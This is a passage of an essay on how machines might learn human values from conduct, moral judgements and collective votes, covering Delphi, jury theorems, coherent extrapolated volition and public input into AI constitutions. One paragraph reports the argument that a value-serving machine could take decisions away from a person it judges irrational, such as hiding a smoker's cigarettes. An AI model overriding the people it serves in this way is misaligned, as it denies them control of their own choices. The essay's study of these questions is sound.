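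In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop she passes on the way. Beth has the same tastes but knows herself better, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program calculates how probable different combinations of tastes, impatience, self-knowledge and false beliefs are, given the route. In one test, the person ended up at the doughnut shop on two days and took a detour to the café on one. The program calculated a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version that didn't model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as a random slip.

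Evans and colleagues then showed the three routes to 50 people, and 54% of them thought she preferred the café. They present this as a majority agreeing with the program, but with a margin of error of 7 points it could easily be an even split. Another experiment is more convincing: 120 people who had already seen evidence that the person liked the café best rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the most plausible explanation of Beth's. Using human judgement as the standard of correctness is also a bit circular, as the researchers more or less admit when they call for alternatives. If people share a mistaken normative assumption, a program that matches their judgements will reproduce it.

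The detour is still a useful idea, because taking one makes little sense unless a person is trying to resist. The bookkeeper might ask the owner to countersign every invoice, or offer to handle the payroll instead of supplier payments. We could also imagine her having to decide a month ahead whether to enter the next false invoice. If temptation only acts when the opportunity is immediate, the tempted thief, with her value of −2, would choose to enter it about 12% of the time, while the contented thief would still do so 70% of the time.

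But an embezzler who plans calmly for years would probably also say yes in advance, even if she thinks embezzling is wrong. Hyperbolic discounting explains giving in to a doughnut better than it explains fraud. It also fails badly for Huck, who decides in advance to turn Jim in and gives way only at the last moment, as Alice does when she walks past the doughnut shop. A program that gives more weight to plans than to last-minute changes of heart would infer that Huck values returning runaway slaves and that friendship is his weakness.

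Such mistakes matter more if the machine is supposed to act on its conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine designed to serve someone's "real" values has a reason to take decisions away from her if it concludes that she is irrational. Few people would mind if it locked the bookkeeper out of the supplier accounts, but people might mind if it hid the smoker's cigarettes, especially if he had never wanted to quit.

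*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives a more hopeful result for imperfect choosers. It considers yes-or-no decisions made on incomplete information, where the person can make two kinds of mistake and minds one more than the other. The less certain the decisions, the easier it is to work out how she weighs the mistakes, and in some such cases this is possible even if she decides badly. For example, every honest bookkeeper pays an obviously genuine invoice, so we learn nothing from that decision. If the invoice looks slightly odd, whether she pays or queries it shows how much she minds paying a fraudster compared with annoying a supplier. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the result still depends on the assumption that she is trying to avoid mistakes. The approach could tell us a lot about how a conscientious bookkeeper thinks, but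 less about one who is committing fraud herself.

### Learning from what people say

If conduct is such a poor guide, a program could learn from people's moral judgements instead. The best-known attempt is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Visitors typed in a short description of an act and got a verdict, such as "it's rude". *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account.

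Delphi was trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, drawn from existing datasets. The judgements came mostly from educated white Americans doing online piecework. On examples it hadn't seen, Delphi matched their verdicts 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, now an old model. It also handled added details fairly well. For example, it classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

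Jiang and colleagues took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that we could discover the principles behind people's moral judgements by collecting their verdicts on many cases and looking for patterns. This method should appeal to anyone who accepts the persistence claim. Shaftesbury thought that even corrupt people approve of honesty when their own interests aren't involved, and the people who judged Delphi's situations had nothing to gain from approving of a stranger's fraud. If Shaftesbury was right, even an embezzler's judgements could have been good training data.

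Early visitors to Delphi soon found its limits. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending \$15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and as wasteful only at \$15 billion. Visitors also got racist and pro-genocide answers from it, and a disclaimer appeared on the site within days. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* mentions that Delphi had trouble with illegal acts such as running a red light, which an emergency might excuse but being in a hurry shouldn't.

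Excuses are a particular problem for a system like Delphi, because its verdict changes with the details and the user chooses which details to give. The bookkeeper would type in "borrowing from a boss who underpays me", and Delphi has no way to find out about the ledger.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that paired a human right with a group of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of them, most often when the statement was about poor or homeless people or people from places at war. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that these people *should* have the right, the figure fell to 0.2%. So some of the errors may have come from the difference between how the world is and how people think it ought to be, which also makes the bookkeeper's conduct misleading. Training on corrected answers to visitors'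 questions roughly halved both figures. The researchers also built a version that checks Delphi's verdicts against ten general moral rules, such as not killing, because Rawls had later decided that principles and particular judgements should correct each other.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) thought that the whole project was mistaken and that greater accuracy wouldn't save it. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, their critique of the 2021 version, they argued that Delphi's makers claimed to describe moral opinion but had built a machine that issues moral verdicts. That seems right about the output, since "it's wrong" doesn't mean "most of our raters would call this wrong". Changing the wording would easily fix this, and Jiang and colleagues now say plainly that Delphi is not fit to guide anyone's decisions. Talat and colleagues also objected to averaging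 the views of people who disagree and to replacing public argument with a machine's answer. These objections matter more when a program has to serve many people than when it is meant to understand one.

Two of their smaller points do apply to one person. The first is that many of the judgements weren't moral. Delphi said it was bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is practical advice. If we ask the bookkeeper whether she "should" forge invoices and she says no, she may mean only that she might get caught. They also cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they read about them than when they had to act in a virtual-reality version. So even a person's honest answers to written questions can be a poor guide to what she would do, and it isn't obvious whether her answers or her actions show her values.

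A program must also infer the verdicts a person hasn't given from the ones she has. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, imagine a household robot that steals some sweets and gets told off. Ideally, it would infer that it shouldn't hurt anyone either, without hurting someone first. They had simulated learners choose repeatedly from short lists of actions that people had scored for morality, and counted how often each learner chose an action scored below 50 out of 100. Learners that grouped actions as people do learned faster and chose fewer of these low-scoring actions along the way. A program learning the bookkeeper's values therefore needs to treat a false invoice as more like padded expenses than like a genuine invoice, as she would, even though the two invoices look almost identical on paper. But Wynn and colleagues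 took the scores people gave as the values to learn. If the bookkeeper scores false invoices at 5 and enters one every month, their method would use her score and ignore the monthly entries.

### How feelings and reflection change values

So far the bookkeeper's values have been fixed numbers that a learner has to discover. But people also learn values from one another and revise them, and *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how they might do this. In the model, a person's morality is a set of weights on six principles, which concern how much she cares about herself, her family, her own group, people she trades favours with, members of a wider cooperative community, and everyone. A child infers adults' weights by watching what they do and how they judge others.

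Suppose, to simplify, that a false invoice benefits the bookkeeper by 100 and harms the owner by 150, including his worry. If she gives her own interests a weight of *w* and his a weight of 1 − *w*, stealing makes sense to her when 100*w* is more than 150(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 0.6. An apprentice who sees her steal will infer that she gives herself more than 60% of the weight.

The model has the same problem as the others here, because it treats choices and judgements as noisy signs of the same weights. If the bookkeeper steals as though *w* were 0.7, and says what clerks ought to do as though it were 0.4, the apprentice will infer a value in between, which describes neither what she does nor what she thinks. The model cannot represent someone who gives the owner's interests their proper weight when judging what to do and then ignores them.

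Its account of how people choose their own values is more helpful. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that learners move their weights towards those of people they care about, such as a parent, and also adjust them to fit their own feelings about particular people. If a man thinks little of gay people and learns that his son is gay, he values his son more than his principles imply he should, and he may change the principles.

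In simulations with 20 people per generation, the second process made a large difference. When a quarter of each generation became attached to someone chosen at random, concern for everyone overtook concern for family and group within about three generations. When they became attached mostly to people they already met often, this took about ten generations. When the simulated people didn't adjust their principles to their feelings, almost nothing changed. The simulations used no human data, but they show that feelings that conflict with someone's principles could lead to better principles or worse ones. When the researchers gave a simulated person with impartial principles someone to hate, the principles became narrower.

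Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use Huck as an example of someone whose attachment to Jim changes his principles. In the novel, Huck never decides that slavery is wrong, so the example doesn't quite fit. Still, a learner that modeled how attachment can change principles might treat Huck's reluctance to turn Jim in as a sign of where his values could go if he thought about it. That would be a better guess at his values than slave-catching.

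The model assumes very little innate morality. It assumes that people naturally give *some* weight to the welfare of others, and leaves open whether they are born sensitive to returned favours or learn to be. The philosopher Peter Railton went further in 2017 and argued that moral learning needs no innate moral faculty. Animals that explore a maze learn a map of it that doesn't depend on their own position, and they learn which parts are good or dangerous. Railton thinks that infants learn about people in much the same way. They form expectations of who helps and who harms, even when they aren't involved themselves, using general abilities such as imagining what someone else feels. On this view, people's moral feelings can disagree with the customs they grew up with, because the feelings also come from their own experience of other people. That fits Huck quite well, since he had spent weeks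 on a raft with Jim.

If Railton is right, the bookkeeper's unease can be good evidence of her values even though she wasn't born with it. Feelings would be weaker evidence in someone with little relevant experience. She has worked beside the owner for years, but a clerk who defrauds a distant insurance company may never have pictured anyone the fraud hurts, so his calm is weak evidence of what he would feel if he had.

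That suggests asking people to reflect before we decide what they value. We might have the bookkeeper add up what she has taken, look at the owner's overdraft, and then say whether she stands by it. This is roughly what Rawls recommended, and it worked on David. But reflection doesn't always lead to the same conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which people answered a puzzle about rational choice, heard an argument for one of the answers, and sometimes changed their minds. They cite another in which the order of the questions affected people's opinions. If the bookkeeper talks first to the owner and then to a friend who thinks all bosses are thieves, she may reach a different conclusion than if she had talked to the friend first. We can avoid some of this by showing her facts without arguments, though we would still have to choose which facts to show her first.

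### What language models call right and what they expect people to do

Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about people who do what they think is wrong, so they are unlikely to treat every theft as a considered preference. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) measures how far models separate what people do from what is right. The researchers described someone who witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud, and varied how serious the crime was and whether the culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. They asked six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

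All six models typically rated reporting as right more than 90% of the time, however close the witness was to the culprit. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and much less often when the culprit was a friend or relative. The models' answers about what they would do themselves were close to their answers about what was right. Their explanations of the predictions about people also used more words about loyalty.

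The study tells us less about people than it may seem to. It acknowledges that without human responses to the same scenarios, it can't establish how well the models' predictions match what people really do. Four annotators did review 80 of the scenarios, and the models' predictions of behaviour agreed with their answers quite well. But the annotators were asked whether each crime *should* be reported, not whether people report it. The models are also no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may answer differently.

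Even so, the results show that a program can represent conduct and moral judgement separately, which simple inverse reinforcement learning doesn't do. It is less clear how the program should act when the two disagree. Someone who accepts the persistence claim would say that people know they should report a crime but fear or affection stops them, so a machine designed to respect their values should follow their judgement. That is probably right for a witness who keeps quiet because he is afraid of the burglar.

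The researchers themselves worry that models which always favor the general rule may be missing something people care about, since loyalty to family is a duty in many cultures. Suppose the bookkeeper's brother finds the false invoices and says nothing, but agrees when asked that it would be right to report her. Perhaps he is too weak to do what he thinks he should. Or perhaps he gave the answer he thought was expected, and really believes that a brother should keep quiet and persuade her to pay the money back. His silence fits both explanations, just as her 70 thefts did. It would help to know whether he is ashamed of keeping quiet, and whether he would think less of another man who turned in his own sister.

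## Combining the moral judgements of many people

The bookkeeper's brother is hard to interpret partly because he is only one person. If we asked a town whether he should report her, some people would answer out of loyalty to their own families, others out of spite, and a few because they falsify their own accounts. We might hope that these errors would cancel out. If people share a moral sense, each answer is a separate estimate of the same thing, like guesses at the weight of an ox, and the majority can be more accurate than almost any one person. If they don't share one, a vote may still be a fair way to decide what to do, but we would learn from it only what most people think.

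### What 101 judges can do

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how accurate a majority can be. His theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, makes three assumptions about a vote between two options:

- One option is correct, whatever the voters decide.
- Every voter has the same probability of choosing it, and that probability is above one half.
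- The voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong tells us nothing about the next.

Given these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows. If *n* people are each right with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. Adding this up for *k* from 51 to 101 gives the chance that the majority of a 101-person panel is right. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

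If 101 people judge independently and each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. With 1,001 people, it is right less than once in a thousand votes. A large vote is therefore much more reliable than one person's opinion if people are right slightly more than half the time, but much less reliable if they are right slightly less than half the time.

The theorem assumes that there is a correct answer, which is easy to accept when a jury decides whether the bookkeeper typed the invoice but more doubtful when it decides whether typing it was wrong. If the moral sense detects facts, as one reading of Shaftesbury holds, the theorem applies directly. It might also apply if morality consists of people's reactions, because it requires only an answer that doesn't depend on the vote. That answer could be how people would react if they knew the facts of the case, and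 voters who are mistaken about those facts could get it wrong. The theorem doesn't apply if moral judgements are like tastes in ice cream, because then there is no correct answer.

### Clear, dulled and indifferent judges

Now suppose that practice or custom has affected some of the judges. Clear judges are right 70% of the time, and dulled ones 30%.

| Panel of 101 | How often the majority is right |
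|---|---|
| All are right 60% of the time | 98% |
| All are right 45% of the time | 16% |
| 61 clear (70%), 40 dulled (30%) | 82% |
| 41 clear (70%), 60 dulled (30%) | 20% |
| 41 clear (70%), 60 indifferent (50%) | 95% |

A panel can cope with 40 dulled judges but not with 60. The last row is more surprising. A judge who is right 30% of the time leans towards the wrong answer, since a judge who had only stopped perceiving the wrong would guess and be right half the time. If 60 judges have no moral perception and toss coins, the other 41 still carry the vote 95% of the time. In Shaftesbury's terms, people who have lost their sense of right and wrong, at least if they have nothing to gain from the result, do much less damage to a vote than people whose sense has become corrupt.

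### Why custom and faction do more damage than private vice

Suppose that each of the 101 judges has one of ten bad habits, such as cheating on taxes or bullying employees. Each judge is right 30% of the time on questions about his own habit and 70% of the time on questions about the other nine. If the habits are spread evenly, only about ten judges are more often wrong than right on any topic, and the majority almost always gets all ten topics right. But if all 101 have the same habit, like the Greeks who left infants outdoors to die, the majority almost never gets that topic right, even though each judge is as accurate overall as before.

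Asking people to judge strangers' conduct can correct for private vice, but not for custom. If Shaftesbury was right, an embezzler may be a good judge of a stranger's embezzlement, since she has no stake in it. But in a society where everyone exposes infants or lives off slaves, almost everyone has a stake in the practice they are judging.

Secret ballots don't solve this either. They stop people from copying one another, but people who have never met may still make the same mistakes because they learned from the same priests and schoolbooks. Suppose custom favours the right answer on 80% of questions, where each judge is right 70% of the time, and the wrong answer on the other 20%, where each is right 20% of the time. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall, like Condorcet's judges, but the majority is right only about 80% of the time instead of 98%, and adding a million more judges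 wouldn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no realistic crowd is infallible, however large, because the influences its members share will sometimes mislead them all.

A faction, such as the parties and sects Hutcheson distrusted, can make a majority's judgement even less reliable. Suppose the panel has a leader and 100 other members, who each have a 50% chance of copying him and otherwise judge for themselves. Everyone who judges independently, including the leader, is right 60% of the time. When the leader is right, about 80% of the members are too, and when he is wrong, only about 30% are right. The majority therefore nearly always agrees with him, so the panel of 101 is no more accurate than one person.

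### Coherent extrapolated volition

A vote counts the judgements people have now. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, instead proposed giving a machine far more intelligent than we are the goal of working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The machine should then act on those wishes where they agree.

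Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. In one sense, Fred wants box B. A harder example resembles the excuses that Butler and Hutcheson described. Fred decides to murder Steve and says that someone has to stop Steve from hurting people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If he did, he would be horrified by what he had planned, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of what Fred wants. The same procedure would presumably exclude the bookkeeper's thefts if she would condemn them once she admitted to herself that she wasn't borrowing.

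Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect people's extrapolated wishes to agree more than their present ones do. Some disagreements rest on mistakes of fact or poor reasoning, and some come from impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought goodwill adds up while hatred cancels out. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other have opposing wishes, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King wished everyone well, so their wishes reinforce each other. Hatreds that are mutual and evenly matched do cancel out, but when most of a society hates the same small minority, that hatred adds up too.

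He didn't assume that people would agree about everything. The 2004 text deals with the remaining disagreement roughly as follows:

- The result isn't a simple majority vote. A strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60%.
- Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing something about.
- Where people's future wishes are unpredictable, the machine should leave their options open.
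- If people's wishes don't agree on anything, the machine mustn't force an answer. It should stop safely, and its builders may try a few other reasonable definitions of what people want.

In the same text, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about building in the rules on strength and prevention from the start. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives an example of leaving disagreement alone. If nearly everyone would want not to be killed by a machine, but they would never agree about pizza toppings, the machine should protect their lives and let them choose their own toppings.

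Leaving things alone isn't always neutral. If people's extrapolated wishes about slavery didn't agree, a machine that therefore didn't act would leave slavery in place. The rule that prevention requires less agreement would help only if enough people would strongly object to slavery after reflection.

### Psychopaths and slaveholders

Extrapolation has to start from values a person already has. David condemned himself once he saw his conduct clearly because he already hated that kind of injustice. *Is Morality Given?*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky in which neither speaker gives his own view, describes hypothetical aliens who keep their promises but kill for fun, and whom no fact or argument could persuade that murder is wrong. A person who had never felt any concern for others might be like these aliens. More knowledge and more time to think might only make him better at getting what he wants.

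A few people who don't care either way would do little harm, like the judges who toss coins. People who want others to suffer are a more serious problem. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to one way of combining wishes, in which people bargain and a lottery picks one of them as dictator if they can't agree. Suppose that 99% of people would create a good future, worth 1 to everyone else, while 1% would create a hell, worth −100. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the 99%. To avoid the lottery, they would agree to almost anything the 1% demanded. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start the bargaining from such a lottery.

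Indifferent people could also be a majority. In 2004, Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20% of people are nice, and that the rest would vote for a rule letting anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He called this a real possibility but declined to have the programmers forbid it in advance, because he didn't trust them to decide which results were acceptable. He suggested at most a "Last Judge" who would look at the outcome and could only approve it or switch the machine off.

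Slaveholding societies are a harder case, since their members were ordinary people. Yudkowsky used slavery as an example of a crime that had once seemed normal, and hoped extrapolation would show us which of our own practices are like it. This could work for people like John Newton, who blamed inattention for his blindness to the slave trade. But many Roman freedmen knew from experience what slavery was like, and some still bought slaves. They didn't think a stranger's suffering counted as much as their own, and that isn't a fact someone could simply have told them.

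Making people more like their ideals may not help either, because their ideals can be bad. Himmler would have felt less nausea about killing if he had become more like the man he wished to be.

The essay *CEV* raises the more general worry that the further we extrapolate people, the harder it may be for their wishes to cohere. A reader suggested finding what people agree on first, and only then extrapolating. But in a society that took slavery for granted, people might have agreed on slavery. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a certain mathematical pattern dies out. Education can give people new wishes as well as reveal old ones, so it isn't obvious that an educated hunter-gatherer's wishes would be his own.

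The persistence claim is one of five claims about the moral sense that people often confuse with one another. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on them less than we might expect.

| Claim | Does a reliable majority vote need it? | Does Yudkowsky's proposal need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The moral sense is innate | No, learned judgements will do | No |
| Everyone has it | No, but those without it mustn't lean the wrong way in large numbers | No, but people who want others to suffer mustn't have much influence |
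| It persists through wrongdoing | Yes, at least when wrongdoers judge other people | Only as a capacity that knowledge and reflection could revive |
| Its verdicts are correct | Yes, more often than not | Not today's verdicts, only those people would reach on reflection |
| People can access its verdicts | Yes, since they have to report them | No, since the machine would model their minds without having to ask |

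The proposal does need reflection to bring people's moral judgements closer together, which isn't on the list. An innate moral sense would make this more likely, particularly if it were the same in everyone. But it could also lead some people towards mercy and others towards retribution as they reflect. People who start with little in common could also come to agree, as scientists sometimes do.

### Getting people to say what they think

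Nobody can yet extrapolate a population's moral judgements, so for now we have to ask people, and their public answers may be a poor guide to what they privately think. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found in 2020 that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately approved of women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Men who were told the true figure became more willing to let their wives look for work. An anonymous poll can therefore reveal a judgement that few people act on.

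An old survey method uses a coin toss to protect people who don't trust a promise of anonymity. Suppose we ask a firm's staff whether they think it's fine to pad their expenses. Each person secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails. If 60% say yes, about 50% did so because of the coin. The remaining 10% are honest yeses from the half who got tails, so about 20% of the whole staff think padding is fine, but nobody can tell which people they are.

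The psychologist Drazen Prelec went further in 2004 with the "Bayesian truth serum", a method of scoring answers. Each person answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. People earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that is more common than the group predicted. The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share. If 40% say that padding expenses is fine and the average prediction was 20%, the score for that answer is log(0.4 ÷ 0.2), or 0.69. The score for the other answer is log(0.6 ÷ 0.8), or −0.29.

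This rewards honesty because people's own opinions affect how common they think those opinions are. Someone who privately thinks padding is fine knows of one person with that opinion whom others don't know about, herself. She will therefore tend to think it is more common than they do and expect them to underestimate it. So she expects to score best by saying what she really thinks, provided that the group is large, other people answer honestly, and everyone reasons from similar background beliefs.

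Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the method in 2012 to ask more than 2,000 psychologists about dubious research practices. They told some participants that honest answers would increase a donation to charity. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of those without this incentive. The difference suggests that ordinary anonymous surveys miss some wrongdoing. Most psychologists who admitted to one of the practices thought it had been defensible.

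That last finding shows the limit of all these methods. They can get people to report their judgements honestly, but people who believe their excuses will honestly report those too. Prelec and two colleagues later proposed using the same kind of data to find correct answers, by choosing whichever answer is more popular than people predict. If we ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes. Those who know better expect many others to get it wrong, so "no" is more common than the group predicts. An abolitionist in a slaveholding town might be in a similar position, but so might a member of a vicious new movement whose neighbours don't realise how many people have joined it.

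Deliberation is the only one of these methods that might change a mistaken judgement. Sharing evidence and perspectives makes people's errors less independent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it usually improves each person's judgement. If discussion raised 101 judges from 45% accuracy to 60%, and their errors stayed independent, the majority would go from being right 16% of the time to 98%. But discussion can also spread misleading evidence or let a confident speaker sway the group. It would be sensible to have people vote secretly before and after they talk, so that we can see what the discussion changed and ask why.

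### What the public wants from AI systems

Some AI companies train their models to follow a written set of principles, which they call a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this makes a model's values easier for the public to understand and debate than training on many separate choices by paid raters does. It also raises the question of who should write the principles.

In the best-known attempt to let the public choose a chatbot's principles, *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers kept the proposals that people with otherwise different opinions supported. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that a model trained on these principles showed less social bias than one trained on a standard constitution. This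 is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the participants' moral judgements were right in general.

The participants were mostly judging how a machine should treat other people, so Shaftesbury would have expected them to judge well. But keeping only the principles that different groups accept removes the ones they disagree about. In a slaveholding society, one of the first principles removed would have been that slavery is wrong.

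*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process offers no formal guarantees, and suggests treating the choice of a constitution as an election with several winners. The outcome then depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose we want ten principles, and 60% of voters all favour the same ten. If we pick the ten principles with the most votes, that faction fills the whole list. A proportional rule would leave about four places for everyone else, which would protect a minority whether its moral judgement is sound or mistaken.

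Moral graph elicitation is meant to find the values behind people's slogans. If we ask people how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, many will say "pro-life" or "pro-choice". According to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), the method uses interviews with a language model to find out what a person would pay attention to when making such a choice. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), the researchers then write each value on a card and ask participants whether someone who moved from one value to another in a given situation would have become wiser. The answers form a graph with arrows pointing towards the wiser values.

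In a trial with 500 Americans, the highest-ranked values often came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, although the researchers hadn't singled them out as experts. The method seems a real improvement on counting slogans. But it still relies on the participants to recognise wisdom, so if custom had led nearly all of them to misjudge slavery, they would probably also misjudge which view of it was wiser.

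*Beyond Preferences* (2026) presents another method, GCAI, which draws principles from people's reasons and values. Participants preferred its constitutions to ones inferred only from people's choices between answers. But they showed little preference between the individual principles, so they apparently liked how the principles fitted together. The paper treats the resulting constitutions as candidates, which the people concerned should discuss and ratify before anyone trains a model on them.

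Companies have made some use of public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, found that respondents largely agreed with its own rules, and changed some rules where they didn't. But OpenAI decided which changes to adopt. In June 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* found no sign that anyone had meaningfully adopted democratic control of AI models' values. It listed difficulties from earlier experiments, including biased selection of participants, shifting public opinion and polarised questions.

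*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording disagreement instead of removing it. Each provision of a national AI constitution would be marked as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the minority's version beside the majority's, with a note of who supports it and why. This wouldn't have freed anyone in a slaveholding society, but it would have kept the abolitionists' text in the document, where a later majority could adopt it. The record would also show whether the same group lost every time.

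### Who decides whose judgement is dulled?

Removing dulled judges can make a panel much more accurate, but somebody has to identify them, and dulled people usually think their own judgement is fine. In the panel with 41 clear judges and 60 dulled ones, the majority is right only 20% of the time. Removing the 60 raises this to more than 99%. If the 60 are in charge and instead remove the 41 for being sentimental or naive, the majority will almost never be right.

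Aristotle thought some people were slaves by nature because they couldn't reason well enough to govern themselves. Anyone who excluded people's moral judgements on that basis would have left out those best placed to say what was wrong with slavery. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge political questions better than others, but he thinks nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could fairly object to being ruled by the rest. The tests for moral dulling are far too crude to meet that standard, since researchers can't even agree on whether diagnosed psychopaths lack remorse.

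Yudkowsky also opposed giving wiser people more weight. He thought it "smacks of disenfranchisement", and that programmers who built in their own criteria of wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy. His later account in Arbital is less strict. It suggests that if the extrapolated wishes of everyone on Earth turned out to be terrible, the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors could be used to veto them. The machine would then try again, leaving out the parts of people that would impose their will on others without caring about those others. This is partly fair, since people who think it fine to override others can hardly complain about being overridden. But the contributors would have a power nobody else had, and their extrapolated wishes might be no better.

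The simulations in *Living constitutions* show how much can depend on such a privilege. Beltoft and colleagues modelled 1,000 citizens, some of them malicious, and a committee of 50 that decided which proposals to accept. Half of the committee's seats went to AI developers. The process withstood attempts to insert harmful provisions until more than 55% of citizens were malicious, but the researchers assumed that every developer was well-meaning. When at least three-quarters of the citizens were malicious and used a mixture of attacks, the typical constitution was almost free of harmful provisions if developers held 75% of the seats, but consisted almost entirely of them if developers held 25%.

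The simulation also has a hidden label marking which proposals are harmful, and each honest committee member recognises harmful proposals 85% of the time, independently of the others. These conditions are close to Condorcet's assumptions. If developers shared a mistaken custom, those assumptions would fail even if none of them were malicious, and reserving more seats for developers would make the result worse. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that reserving more seats also gives citizens less power.

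Even a process that included everyone alive would exclude most of the people it affects, because the participants would be vastly outnumbered by the people who came after them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses C. S. Lewis's fear, in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), that one generation would gain the power to decide what all later ones value. Lewis called the people who would hold this power "conditioners", and Carlsmith thinks the programmers in Yudkowsky's proposal resemble them. Carlsmith disagrees with much of Lewis's argument, but Lewis's worry seems right, particularly if our generation has a mistaken custom that it can't see, and it is a good reason to let later generations revise whatever we decide.

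Courts have a more modest way of dealing with unreliable judges. A judge who owns shares in a company doesn't hear cases about it. Nobody needs to prove that her conscience has decayed or know the right verdict in advance, because anyone can check whether she owns shares. Similarly, the bookkeeper could vote on everything, including what embezzlers deserve, except what should happen to her. This wouldn't work for a custom that benefits nearly everyone who has a vote, where it would be better to give a vote to the people it harms.
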